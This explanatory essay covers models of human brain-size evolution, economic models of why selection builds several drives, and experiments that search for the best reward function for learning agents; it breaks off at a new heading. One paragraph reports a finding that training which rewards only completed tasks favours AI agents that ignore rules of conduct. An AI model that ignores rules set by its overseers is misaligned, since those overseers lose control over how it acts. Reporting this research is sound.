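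Part of the conflict comes from treating the brain as a single quantity. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* compares the whole brain with two regions involved in planning and self-control in primates. Species that travel further each day, presumably because their food is harder to find, have larger brains and larger versions of both regions. Population density, a rough measure of social demands, mattered about as much as travel for the frontal pole, at the front of the brain, but much less for the whole brain, and it had no significant effect on the other region. The methods also vary. The 44 published studies covered in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* used different samples of species and different measures of both brains and behaviour.

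Better measurements would still not show which caused which. If large-brained species live in large groups, group life may have favoured large brains, or animals that had large brains for other reasons may have been able to manage larger groups. On balance, the comparisons show that ecology predicts whole-brain size better than group size does, though not by enough to rule out a social contribution in primates. None of them explains why the human brain reached 1.3 kilograms instead of stopping at 0.7.

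### A model based on energy

González-Forero and Gardner tried to predict that number. In their model, a female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills. She uses these skills to obtain more energy for further growth and for offspring. Her genes determine how much of her growth energy goes to each tissue at each age.

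The modelled woman obtains energy by facing four kinds of challenge. In ecological challenges, she uses her skill against nature alone, as when she forages by herself. In cooperative challenges, a partner of the same age helps her. In the other two kinds, she competes against another individual, or she and a partner compete against another pair. For each mixture of challenges, the researchers looked for a growth plan that no rare mutant could improve on, given what everyone else was doing. They then compared the resulting adult brain and body with those of real women.

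The best match came from a mix of 60 percent ecological challenges, 30 percent cooperative challenges, 10 percent competition between groups and roughly no competition between individuals. This mix predicted a brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to the observed 1.31.

These percentages describe how often an individual faces each kind of challenge, and do not mean that cooperation caused 30 percent of the brain's growth. In the model, cooperation makes brains smaller, because an individual can rely on her partner's skill and put less energy into her own. The mix that best matches Neanderthals is 80 percent ecological challenges and 20 percent cooperative ones, and it produces brains larger than ours because individuals solve more problems alone. Competition between individuals can also enlarge the brain, but it uses energy that the body needs for growth, so the result is a large brain in a body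 smaller than a modern human's.

A human-sized brain could also evolve only if the benefit of learning more skills declined slowly. If the first few skills bring in nearly all the food that skill can provide, a brain that can hold more skills adds little benefit. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have kept learning worthwhile, because a young person surrounded by skilled adults always has something useful left to learn. Their model does not include culture, so this is an interpretation of one of its curves.

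McElreath, who was not involved in the work, welcomed the model because its predictions are exact enough to be proved wrong. He called ecological factors the clear winner but warned that some results depend on details such as how skill translates into reproduction. The researchers also had to choose values for several quantities that nobody has measured well, including how much energy learning takes. They picked values that gave a good match to human growth when all challenges were ecological, then varied the mix of challenges. They defend this as a reasonable starting point because the main obstacle to a large brain is thought to be the energy it uses, but it favors the ecological explanation from the start.

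Skills in the model are also useful only for obtaining energy, so an ancestor would gain nothing there by using her intelligence to choose a reliable mate or to keep a violent neighbour away from her children. The model is therefore evidence against competition for food as the cause of large brains, but much weaker evidence against social life in general.

### A by-product of selection for fertility

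The 2018 model gave only the end point of evolution. González-Forero's 2024 version also follows the changes along the way and reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of seven hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees). In the run that leads to *Homo sapiens*, the brain evolves from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms.

The new version also made it possible to separate what selection acts on directly from what changes along with it. An individual's chance of surviving from one age to the next is constant in the model, and her fertility depends only on how many mature egg follicles she has. Direct selection therefore acts on follicles alone. Brain size at age *a* changes in each step by

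ι × Σ L(a, j) × s(j)

where *s(j)* is the strength of selection on follicles at age *j*, *L(a, j)* is the genetic correlation between brain size at age *a* and follicles at age *j* (strictly, a covariance), and ι is the supply of mutations. The sum runs over all ages. If every *L* is zero, the brain does not evolve at all.

The correlation between brain size and follicle count arises from how the body uses energy over a lifetime. A mutation that directs more energy to a girl's brain at first leaves less for the rest of her body. If food is hard to get and learning keeps improving her ability to get it, her skills later bring in more energy than her brain used, and some of that energy goes into follicles. The mutation spreads because of these follicles, and average brain size increases as it spreads. González-Forero concludes that ecology, and possibly culture, caused the expansion by creating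 this correlation, without direct selection for a large brain.

Although the brain is a by-product in the model, the female uses it to obtain the extra energy. The finding that it is a by-product follows from the model's assumptions. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that if survival is constant and only follicles affect fertility, nothing else can be under direct selection. If cleverness also made an individual less likely to be eaten, selection would act on cleverness directly. In 2016, Grabowski argued that strong selection on brain size drove the growth of both brain and body, though his method assumed that selection on other traits did not matter.

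Whether the brain in the model is an adaptation depends on whether indirect effects count. Early in the expansion, a larger brain raises fitness when all its effects are counted. By the time brains reach modern size, a slightly smaller one would be better, but the brain does not shrink to that size, because genes control how energy is allocated, not brain size itself. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles conclude that modern human brain size in the model is not an adaptation. The result still shows that a costly and useful organ can grow a great deal without direct selection for its size, which many biologists had thought implausible.

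González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite evidence that genes active in the brain are often active in the testes too, and that genes linked to skull shape are particularly active in the female reproductive system. This evidence makes a connection between brains and fertility more believable. But the correlation in the model comes from energy budgets, and shared genes could connect the two traits in a different way.

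The model matches the fossil record unevenly. Its run for *Homo sapiens* fits fairly well, and it correctly has later species taking longer to grow their brains. But the runs for Neanderthals and for *Homo heidelbergensis*, a large-brained species that lived about 600,000 years ago, reach their final brain size far too early. If each step lasts about 11,500 years, both take roughly 1.1 million years or less to evolve from a small-brained ancestor, which puts their large brains well before any in the fossil record. In the run for *Homo habilis*, one of the earliest members of the genus, the brain swings between 400 grams and almost 1,000 before it settles at the right value. The paper describes these swings as unrealistic and attributes them partly to the sudden change of conditions at the start of each run.

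### Why only one lineage went so far

In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 hominin skulls and found that brains grew within species over time, and faster in later species. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also reports that the increase in brain size relative to body size accelerated. Püschel and colleagues argue against a single constant selection pressure as the explanation. The pattern would fit a feedback in which larger brains allowed more elaborate culture, language or social life, which in turn made larger brains more useful, but it does not show which of these was responsible.

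A changing climate could also have raised the demands, but the evidence for this is weak. In *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021) matched fossils from the past million years with reconstructions of the climate where each individual lived. Temperature was a major predictor of body size, but the environmental measures that correlated with brain size explained only a little of its variation. Climate is a crude guide to how hard it was to find food, so these results don't refute the ecological explanation, but they give it little support.

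González-Forero and Gardner recognise that their result leaves open why so few animals have evolved exceptionally large brains, when many have trouble finding food. If the answer is that learning remained useful for longer in human ancestors, that also needs explaining. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) presents a model in which brains store information that animals discover or copy from others. Under some conditions, copying becomes accurate enough for knowledge to accumulate over generations, and brain size and knowledge then increase together. These conditions are narrow, which would help to explain why the process is so rare.

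This explanation fits the timing of only part of the brain's growth. Stone tools suggest that knowledge began to accumulate in this way in the Middle Pleistocene, which started less than 800,000 years ago. By then *Homo erectus* already had a brain of around 1,000 grams, about twice that of *Australopithecus*. González-Forero's model produces a brain of that size by increasing the share of ecological challenges, without slowly diminishing returns from learning, but nobody has good data on how early hominins spent their time. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles admit that the shares for early species look doubtful. In the model, these species get food mostly by cooperating, whereas cooperative feeding varies a good deal among living chimpanzees.

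Ancestral body size may have mattered too. When González-Forero simulated small-bodied ancestors under the same conditions that produced the human brain, the brain disappeared. With only ecological challenges, the brain grew whatever the ancestors' body size. A lineage could therefore face the right problems and still fail to evolve a large brain, either because its ancestors were too small or because it faced those problems with others rather than alone.

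Even within the genus *Homo*, brains did not always get larger over time. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, made stone tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa at the same time as the Neanderthals, had a brain of between 465 and 610 cubic centimetres.

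## Why selection builds many drives instead of one desire for offspring

People have many drives, which are evolved motivational mechanisms, such as hunger, that make an animal seek or avoid something for its own sake. Some of these drives can lead a person to have fewer children. Selection favours whatever raises reproductive success, so it is not obvious why humans did not instead evolve a single desire to have as many descendants as possible. An animal that can learn and plan could in principle pursue that one goal and value food, warmth and company only as means to it.

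### Carrying out adaptations

*The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992) describes organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. Selection has built the mechanisms that an animal inherits, and these mechanisms, together with whatever the animal encounters, cause its behaviour. If a mechanism responds badly to an unusual situation, selection can only make that mechanism rarer in later generations.

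Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who thinks of people as fitness-maximisers will ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanisms for liking salt she has inherited, if any, and how well these matched the body's need for salt and the chances of finding it in the Pleistocene, the period that ended about 12,000 years ago. Their question has an answer even if the salt is bad for her.

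Tooby and Cosmides think people have inherited mechanisms for many different tasks, such as learning a language and judging from a rival's posture whether he is about to attack. They think any goals these mechanisms involve are probably ones like "stay warm" or "protect your infant". A goal such as "maximize your fitness", they add, is probably impossible to build into any computational system, though they acknowledge that some researchers see this somewhat differently.

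That last claim seems too strong, because a person can want to have as many children as possible. But no brain can work out, for every mouthful and every conversation, which choice will lead to the most descendants. Several economists have modeled how selection would deal with this lack of knowledge.

### A reward for eating

Economists use "utility" for a number that represents how much an individual wants something. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) examines when selection would attach utility to an act such as eating, and not just to reproductive success.

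In their model an agent has one opportunity to eat. Success might mean surviving long enough to reproduce. The probability of success is *p* if the agent eats and *q* if it does not, so the true gain from eating is *p* − *q*. This gain varies, since a jealous rival may be guarding the food, or a drought may make it dangerous to go without. The agent has only rough signs of both probabilities, from which it forms an estimate, *d*, of the gain. Success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. The act of eating has a utility of *y*, whatever happens afterwards. The agent eats if

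y + d > 0

Here *y* is the drive. If it is zero, the agent eats only when it believes eating will help it succeed. Mutations make *y* larger or smaller, and selection favours the value that leads to success most often.

If the agent interprets its information correctly, the best value of *y* is zero. It will still make mistakes, but a drive would only add more. If it misinterprets its information, the best drive makes it start eating exactly at the point where eating becomes worthwhile. Formally, the average true gain on occasions when *d* equals −*y* has to be zero.

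Suppose an agent meets three situations equally often. Eating raises its chance of success by 0.10 in the first and by 0.02 in the second, but lowers it by 0.10 in the third, where a leopard is watching the food. Each figure includes a benefit of 0.06 because a meal today is also a reserve against famine months from now. The agent doesn't know this, so it underestimates the value of eating by 0.06 each time.

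| Situation | True gain | Agent's estimate | No drive (y = 0) | y = 0.06 | y = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, food nearby | +0.10 | +0.04 | Eats | Eats | Eats |
| Fairly full, food nearby | +0.02 | −0.04 | Refuses | Eats | Eats |
| Leopard near the food | −0.10 | −0.16 | Refuses | Refuses | Eats |
| Mean gain | | | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.007 |

A drive of 0.06 cancels the agent's error and gives the best result, though with only three situations, any drive between 0.04 and 0.16 would do equally well. A drive of 0.20 makes the agent eat even next to the leopard, which is worse than having no drive.

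A drive is useful when it corrects an error that would otherwise lead to the wrong choice, so the strength of the best drive does not match the value of the food. Eating on every occasion would bring an average gain of 0.007, but a drive of that strength would not change any decision. If food were far more valuable, with true gains of 0.60, 0.52 and 0.40, an agent that still overlooked 0.06 of each gain would eat every time without any drive.

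The same drive can become harmful when circumstances change. Suppose food becomes so plentiful that famine no longer occurs. Eating then loses the benefit that the agent used to overlook, so the true gains fall to +0.04, −0.04 and −0.16, which match the agent's estimates. With a drive of 0.06, the agent still eats in the first two situations, and its mean gain is zero. Without the drive, it would eat only in the first, for a mean gain of 0.013. Plenty also makes the second situation, being fairly full with food nearby, more common. If it accounts for eight occasions in ten and the others for one each, the drive produces an average loss of 0.028. The agent then usually eats despite correctly estimating that eating will leave it worse off, as people surrounded by cheap food often do.

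### Close decisions

An agent's error need not be the same size every time. Suppose the true gain from eating is, on average,

0.03 + 0.5d

When the agent estimates a gain of 0.20, the true gain is 0.13, so it overrates the food. The best drive is still +0.06, even if most occasions are like this and the agent overrates food on average. Overrating the food does no harm on these occasions, because eating is the right choice anyway. Without the drive, the agent makes mistakes when its estimate lies between −0.06 and zero, because it refuses food that would help. A small change in a drive affects only close decisions like these, so Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection adjusts drives to correct errors in close decisions rather than the average error.

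If the agent's estimate is a less reliable guide to the true gain, the drive should be stronger. With a true gain of 0.03 + 0.1*d*, the best drive is 0.30, which outweighs the agent's judgement in all but extreme cases. Samuelson and Swinkels give blinking as an example. People can hold off blinking for only a few seconds before the urge becomes irresistible, and they hardly ever have reliable information that it would be better to keep their eyes open.

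Drives are still a poor substitute for knowledge. In another of their examples, the agent knows exactly how likely it is to succeed if it eats, which can be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Its chance without eating is always one-third, but its information about this is worthless. Working the example through gives a success rate of 50 percent with no drive and 52.5 percent with the best one, which is *y* = ⅓. If the agent knew both probabilities, it would succeed 55.6 percent of the time, so the best drive provides less than half of the improvement that full knowledge would.

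### Why food in sight is more tempting

People have several drives partly because they misjudge different things to different degrees. A hunter may have a taste for meat, a dislike of exertion and a fear of predators, and each can correct a different misjudgment. But an agent doesn't need a separate drive for an act if it understands what the act leads to. A person who enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't also need a drive to court.

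Selection cannot attach a separate utility to every act, however, because ways of getting food change too quickly. The same liking for meat has to guide both someone deciding whether to go hunting and someone with a steak in front of them. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that hunters often had fairly good information about that week's hunt, but that people were less reliable judges of whether they could safely skip a meal, because famine could follow even many good years.

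Suppose the best strength for the drive to eat is 0.02 when deciding whether to hunt and 0.08 when a steak is within reach. A single utility for eating can't produce both. Selection can also attach a utility to the sight and smell of a steak, because they are dependable cues. If eating is worth 0.02 and leaving a visible steak uneaten is worth −0.06, the difference between eating and refusing is 0.08 when the steak is there. Someone deciding whether to hunt has no steak to leave uneaten, so only the 0.02 counts.

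Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why people put a bowl of cashews away before dinner. People most prefer to have no cashews in sight, but if the cashews are on the table, they would rather eat them than sit in front of them without eating. In the model, such conflicts occur even in the environment where the drives evolved, because they help an agent rely on its own judgement where that judgement is good and override it where it is not. Such conflicts could also arise simply because appetites evolved in a world with less food.

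The explanation depends on a plausible assumption about which judgements were reliable. If people had judged the risk of famine well and the risks of hunting badly, the model would predict the opposite pattern, with meat less tempting when it was within reach.

### What ancestors' experience adds

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) approaches the problem by distinguishing two kinds of facts. Some, such as fatty food being a good source of energy, stay true long enough for selection to adapt a species to them. Others, such as where the prey is today, are local, and only the individual can learn them. Selection shapes utility to fit the lasting facts, and the individual uses what it has learned to choose whatever it expects to bring the most utility.

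They argue that a desire for offspring alone would be enough if people were born knowing the lasting facts. But nobody is born knowing that the match between her immune system and her partner's affects their children's health. Instead, people seem to like the smell of partners with compatible immune systems. Alternatively, selection could specify the right act for every combination of local facts. Utility does depend partly on circumstances, since a cold drink is more pleasant on a hot day, but a complete list of responses would be enormous and would leave the individual nothing to work out.

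Rayo and Robson prove that under certain conditions a simpler arrangement leads to the best choice that the two sources of information together allow. It has the form

utility = offspring + a term for the act itself

The term for the act depends on the lasting facts but not on the local ones. In their simplest example, an individual chooses an amount *x*, and its number of offspring falls with the square of the distance between *x* and an ideal amount that nobody knows exactly. Suppose *x* is the amount of fat in a person's diet, in arbitrary units. Ancestral experience suggests 10, while the person's own evidence suggests 4. If ancestral experience is three times as precise, the best guess is

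0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5

A person who wanted only offspring and had only her own evidence would choose 4. The following utility makes her choose 8.5:

utility = offspring − 3(x − 10)²

She finds it unpleasant to get far from 10, and she can feel this without knowing that 10 was best for her ancestors. The multiplier is 3 because ancestral experience is three times as precise as her own evidence. If the two were equally precise, the multiplier would be 1 and she would choose 7. If her own evidence were perfect, the multiplier would be zero and she would want only offspring.

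In a later version of the paper, Rayo and Robson (2013) argue that the strength of a preference depends on how ignorant the individual is of an outcome's significance, and is not proportional to the outcome's contribution to fitness, as is commonly believed. This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels, but drives work less well in their model. Rayo and Robson's individual uses its own evidence perfectly and lacks only ancestral evidence, which the drive can supply in full. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the individual also misreads its own evidence, and a single number cannot correct all of its mistakes.

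Rayo and Robson illustrate their idea with hikers on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are more dangerous in total because hikers have to cross so many of them. A hiker hardly ever has a good reason to approach a polar bear, so ancestral experience of large carnivores is a better guide than anything the hiker is likely to learn on the spot. But hikers often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether it is safe depends on the river and the day, so it makes more sense to leave that decision to the hiker.

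The model also covers learning from others. Suppose one animal watches another with the same inherited tendencies make a choice, then makes its own. If the first animal goes against a strong inherited tendency, its own evidence must have been strong, so the second should pay attention. In Rayo and Robson's example, the second animal adjusts its choice half as much as the first did when ancestral experience carries no information, two-thirds as much when ancestral experience is as precise as one animal's own evidence, and almost as much when ancestral experience is far more precise. Rayo and Robson connect this with experiments by Michael Cook and Susan Mineka, in which monkeys with no inborn fear of snakes readily learned it from watching a frightened monkey, but were much harder to teach to fear flowers. The result fits the model loosely, since the model does not explain why monkeys would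 inherit a readiness to learn this fear instead of the fear itself.

### Too few children to learn from

Learning from experience which acts lead to offspring would work badly, as Robson (2001) explains in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*. People have few children, so a person who judged each way of living by the number of children it produced would often draw the wrong conclusion from so small a sample.

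Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, work through a simple case. Option A produces two offspring with probability ⅔ and one with probability ⅓. Option B has these probabilities the other way round. An individual tries each option once, keeps the one that did better, and tosses a coin if they tie. A does better with probability ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9, and they tie with probability 4/9, so the individual settles on A with probability

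4/9 + ½ × 4/9 = 2/3

The type that experiments makes the wrong choice one time in three, and averages about 1.56 offspring once it has settled on an option. A type with an inherited preference for A is always right and averages 5/3, or about 1.67. After 20 generations at those rates, a lineage with the inherited preference would be about four times as large as one that started at the same size and relied on experiment.

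The inherited preference is better here because A remains the better option from one generation to the next. If A were better in some valleys and B in others, an inherited preference for A would often be wrong. In Robson's solution, selection fixes how much the individual values something that comes often, such as food, and the individual learns where to get it. Food is then a proxy, meaning something an animal pursues that was correlated with reproductive success in the conditions where the drive evolved. A bird eats many times a day, so it can quickly learn which places are good. Robson describes an experiment in which great tits had to choose between two options with unknown odds of success. They gave up some immediate reward to find out more, and came within 5 percent of the highest payoff theoretically possible.

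*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) proves a stronger result for choices of this kind. An individual whose utility reflects its expected rate of producing offspring can adapt quickly to any unknown odds by following a simple rule, without forming beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that works for all possible odds must behave as if it used that utility. Researchers have also looked for good proxies by having computers search for the rewards that make a learning agent most successful.

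Robson compares drives to the scores used by IBM's chess program Deep Blue. A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks a limited number of moves ahead and scores the resulting positions, giving points for each remaining piece and for other features. The designers might derive these points from many complete games, based on how much each piece contributed to winning. In the same way, pleasure in eating can stand in for consequences too distant for an animal to foresee.

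Utilities also take less information to specify than choices. If an animal may have to choose between any two of 100 foods, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs. Robson points out that selection could fix the right choice for every pair separately, or it could give each food a utility and let the animal pick the food with the higher one. The second method needs only 100 values and a way to compare them.

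### When everyone shares the same luck

In some environments, even an individual that knew the odds perfectly would harm its lineage by trying to have as many offspring of its own as possible, so lack of knowledge is not the only obstacle to a single desire for offspring. Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo published a model of this in 2011, and *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) builds on it.

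Suppose an insect that reproduces without mating can lay its eggs in a valley or on a hill. In 80 percent of generations the hill is too dry, and only the eggs in the valley survive. In the other 20 percent a flood kills everything in the valley, and only the eggs on the hill survive. Each insect that chose the right place leaves two offspring. An insect that wants as many offspring as possible should always choose the valley, but if all its relatives do the same, the first flood wipes them all out.

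A lineage does better if its members inherit a tendency to choose the valley only some of the time. If 80 percent of them choose it, the lineage multiplies by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 in a dry generation and by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 in a flood. Over ten generations with two floods, it grows by a factor of

1.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 6.9

If 90 percent choose the valley, the factor is only about 4.4.

| Share choosing the valley | Average chance of success for each insect | Long-run growth per generation |
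|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | × 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.21 |
| 90% | 74% | × 1.16 |
| 100% | 80% | Extinct at the first flood |

Growth is fastest when the share of insects choosing the valley equals the share of generations in which the valley is the right choice, a pattern called probability matching. Each insect then succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the time, but its lineage outgrows any that uses a different mix. As with the type that alternates between one and three offspring, growth multiplies across generations, so one very bad generation can cancel many good ones.

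This qualifies Samuelson and Swinkels's result that no drive can improve on correct reasoning. They measure evolutionary success by an individual's probability of success, which is the right measure only if individuals don't all succeed or fail together.

Exact matching depends on strict assumptions. Everyone in a generation has to face the same conditions, and the wrong choice has to leave no offspring. The odds must stay the same over time, each generation's conditions must be independent of the last and of what the animals do, and the lineage has to be so large that chance doesn't alter the proportions. If each insect faced a separate risk of flood, always choosing the valley would be best, because most of the lineage would survive every generation. Brennan and colleagues calculate that if the conditions are shared in only half of generations, the best share choosing the valley is 88 percent.

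Other work supports the distinction between shared and individual risk but shows that it depends on how births and deaths are modeled. According to Robson and Robalino, Robatto and Szentes found in 2013 that the distinction disappears in a model where births and deaths happen continuously and don't depend on age. Robson and Larry Samuelson showed in 2019 that it generally returns when births and deaths do depend on age, although shared risk is not always the worse kind. In experiments that Oprea and Robalino reported in 2024, people treated the two kinds of risk differently, even though only the people in the laboratory shared the outcome. This is some evidence for an evolved aversion to shared risk, but laboratory gambles are very different from risks to a lineage's survival.

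Brennan and colleagues conclude that training which rewards only completed tasks favours AI agents that ignore rules of conduct. An agent that learns from human rewards instead comes to follow the task or the rule as often as people reward each, though later training on tasks alone can undo this. Their proofs cover an idealised learner, and their only experiments used small neural networks.

### What the models take for granted

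All these models calculate the best possible drive and assume that selection will find it. Rayo and Robson say that they do not model the evolutionary process, but instead treat utility as if Nature had chosen it. Samuelson and Swinkels give a reason to think that selection could find the best drive. Under their assumptions, fitness rises steadily towards a single peak as *y* approaches its best value, so small mutations that make an animal like meat slightly more or less would be enough to reach it. This argument is convincing for the strength of an existing drive, but less so for a new drive, which requires a way to detect the right thing and a connection from that detector to behaviour.

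Selection is also weak near the best value. In the insect example, a lineage that sends 85 percent of its members to the valley instead of 80 falls behind by less than 1 percent per generation. Chance can easily outweigh such a small advantage, so the strengths of real drives probably match these models' predictions only roughly.

The models also assume limits on what an individual can know. Samuelson and Swinkels require their agent to interpret all its information by a single rule, although proper reasoning would treat reliable and unreliable signs differently. They show that drives are still useful under even the best single rule. They also explain why selection would have trouble supplying the missing knowledge. A mutation can easily make carrots taste better, but a brain born knowing about vitamin A and its effects would need a great many coordinated changes. People cannot easily learn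 such things for themselves either, since no one has enough children to find out by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births. These are good reasons to expect some limit on knowledge, but the models do not predict how strict it is, even though the strength of every drive in them depends on it.

Another problem is that both models of information start with an agent that already wants reproductive success, and evaluate whether it would benefit from wanting something else as well. Other drives almost certainly evolved first. Robson assumes that utility came before advanced intelligence, because the brain's reward centres are in much older structures than the ones people use for deliberate reasoning. The models therefore explain little about how drives began, but they are more useful for explaining why selection didn't replace drives with a single desire for offspring once human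 ancestors could reason.

A card experiment that Robson describes suggests that human choices still depend on feelings. Antoine Bechara and his colleagues asked people to pick cards from four decks, two of which offered larger wins but lost money in the long run. Healthy people began to avoid the bad decks before they could explain why, and skin measurements showed that they responded emotionally to those decks. People with damage to an area at the front of the brain showed no such response and kept choosing the bad decks even after they understood that they were losing money by doing so.

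The philosopher of economics Jack Vromen is more critical of Robson's account, in which inherited utilities guide flexible choice. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* (2003), he argues that the account neglects relevant ideas from other evolutionary theories, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

The models' most distinctive prediction, that drives are strongest where individuals were most ignorant, is also hard to test because there is no independent measure of what human ancestors misjudged in close decisions. Without one, the theory can fit too many outcomes. For example, it explains why hikers fear bears more than rivers on the grounds that people can judge a river for themselves. It could also have explained the opposite, since a person who misjudges a river may not survive to learn from the mistake.

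## Experiments that search for the best reward for a learning agent

The programmer of a simulation knows exactly what its agents can perceive and remember, whereas nobody can measure what human ancestors misjudged. Researchers can also give an artificial agent one drive after another and measure how well it does with each.

These experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and learns to act in ways that bring more of it. The reward function is the rule that assigns this number. Engineers usually write it to describe a task. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, instead had a computer search for the reward function that would make an agent score highest on a separate measure of fitness.

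### A search within a search

The outer search tests each candidate reward function by giving it to a new agent and placing the agent in an environment drawn at random from a set. The agent spends its whole life there, learning from its rewards, and this learning is the inner search. The outer search then scores that life by a fitness function, such as the number of meals eaten, and repeats the test with new agents in other environments. It keeps the candidate with the highest average score. The agent never receives its fitness score, and nothing it learns passes to the next agent.

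The optimal reward function, r*, is the candidate *r* that maximises

E[F(h)]

Here *h* is the full history of an agent's life with reward function *r*. The outer objective is fitness, and *F(h)* is the fitness of that life. *E* is the average over the environments and over chance events within each life.

The candidates always include one that rewards fitness itself, for instance with a point for each meal, so the best candidate can never do worse than that one. The experiments can show how much better the best candidate does and what else it rewards.

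### Water that earns no fitness

The first environment is a grid of 36 squares, with walls that divide it into four connected rooms. One corner has food and another has water. Their positions differ between environments but stay the same throughout an agent's life of 75,000 steps. Eating ends hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average.

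Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which assigned different numbers between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the first row matters most. There, the reward is 0.04 lower per step when the agent is thirsty. Agents with this reward function learned to walk back and forth between water and food, and they achieved higher fitness than agents rewarded for fitness alone. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties around 0.04 worked well. Some other reward functions kept agents free of thirst much more of the time, but those agents ate too rarely.

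The penalty helps because of how the agent learns. It uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate, *Q*, of the future reward that each action will bring in each situation. After taking action *a* in situation *s*, the agent updates its estimate:

Q_new(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next situation)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The discount factor γ, which was 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.

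Suppose a thirsty agent happens to drink, walk to the food and eat. If only eating earns reward, the first meal raises the agent's estimate of the value of eating. A later trip raises the estimate for the step just before eating, and it takes many trips for the increase to reach drinking. With a penalty for thirst, the estimate for drinking rises almost at once, because drinking immediately ends the penalty.

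The best fitness-based reward function also gave a slightly negative reward for being hungry. Agents did very poorly when that reward was zero instead. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent's estimates of the value of its actions all start close to zero. If each hungry step brings a negative reward, the actions the agent has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it explores, even though the definition of success is unchanged.

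### Playing with empty boxes

In the second environment, the food is hidden in two boxes in different corners. A closed box always contains food. After opening a box, the agent has one step to eat the food before it escapes. Each meal adds one to fitness. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions based on hunger and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reports the results in more detail.

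In one version of the experiment, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so agents could not gain fitness during that time. Under the best reward function, agents received a reward of −0.05 for each hungry step, or −0.01 if a box was half-open. They therefore spent the first half of their lives learning to find and open boxes, and they ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared.

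The best fitness-based reward function charged 0.01 for every hungry step, whatever the agent did. In the foodless half of life, all its estimates would drift towards the same value:

−0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = −1

The agent had no reason to prefer opening a box to walking into a wall. It could begin to learn that boxes lead to food only once they contained food.

The best agents also ran between the two boxes, while those with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so it takes ten steps on average to close, longer than the walk to the other box. The researchers chose that probability to make running between boxes worthwhile. Some reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents did not stop to eat.

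### A bird that cannot remember

In the third environment, a simulated bird searches for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. It can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's square. When it eats one, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors.

This bird builds a model of its world by counting what followed each action, then plans the best actions according to that model. The model wrongly assumes that the bird's current observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. The worm's location depends on where the bird has already looked, which the bird's observations do not include.

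The candidate reward functions had two parts:

reward = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

The number *c* counts the steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is 0.5β₂ if that was two steps ago and 0.98β₂ if it was 50 steps ago. A positive β₂ therefore rewards the bird for doing things it hasn't done recently.

| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
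|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird with the best reward function ate about 376 times as many worms as the bird rewarded only for eating, which did far worse than a bird that moved at random. The bird rewarded only for eating moves at random until it finds its first worm. Its model then records that this corridor leads to food, so the bird keeps returning there. But the next worm is in another corridor and stays there until the bird eats it. Each failure lowers the estimated chance of food in the first corridor, but never to zero, so the bird has no reason to look elsewhere.

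With the best reward function, the bird has the same faulty model and false expectation of food, but it still visits the other corridors because it hasn't been there recently. The reward for eating is small but necessary, since without it the bird would mostly ignore a worm it was standing on.

### When rewarding fitness is enough

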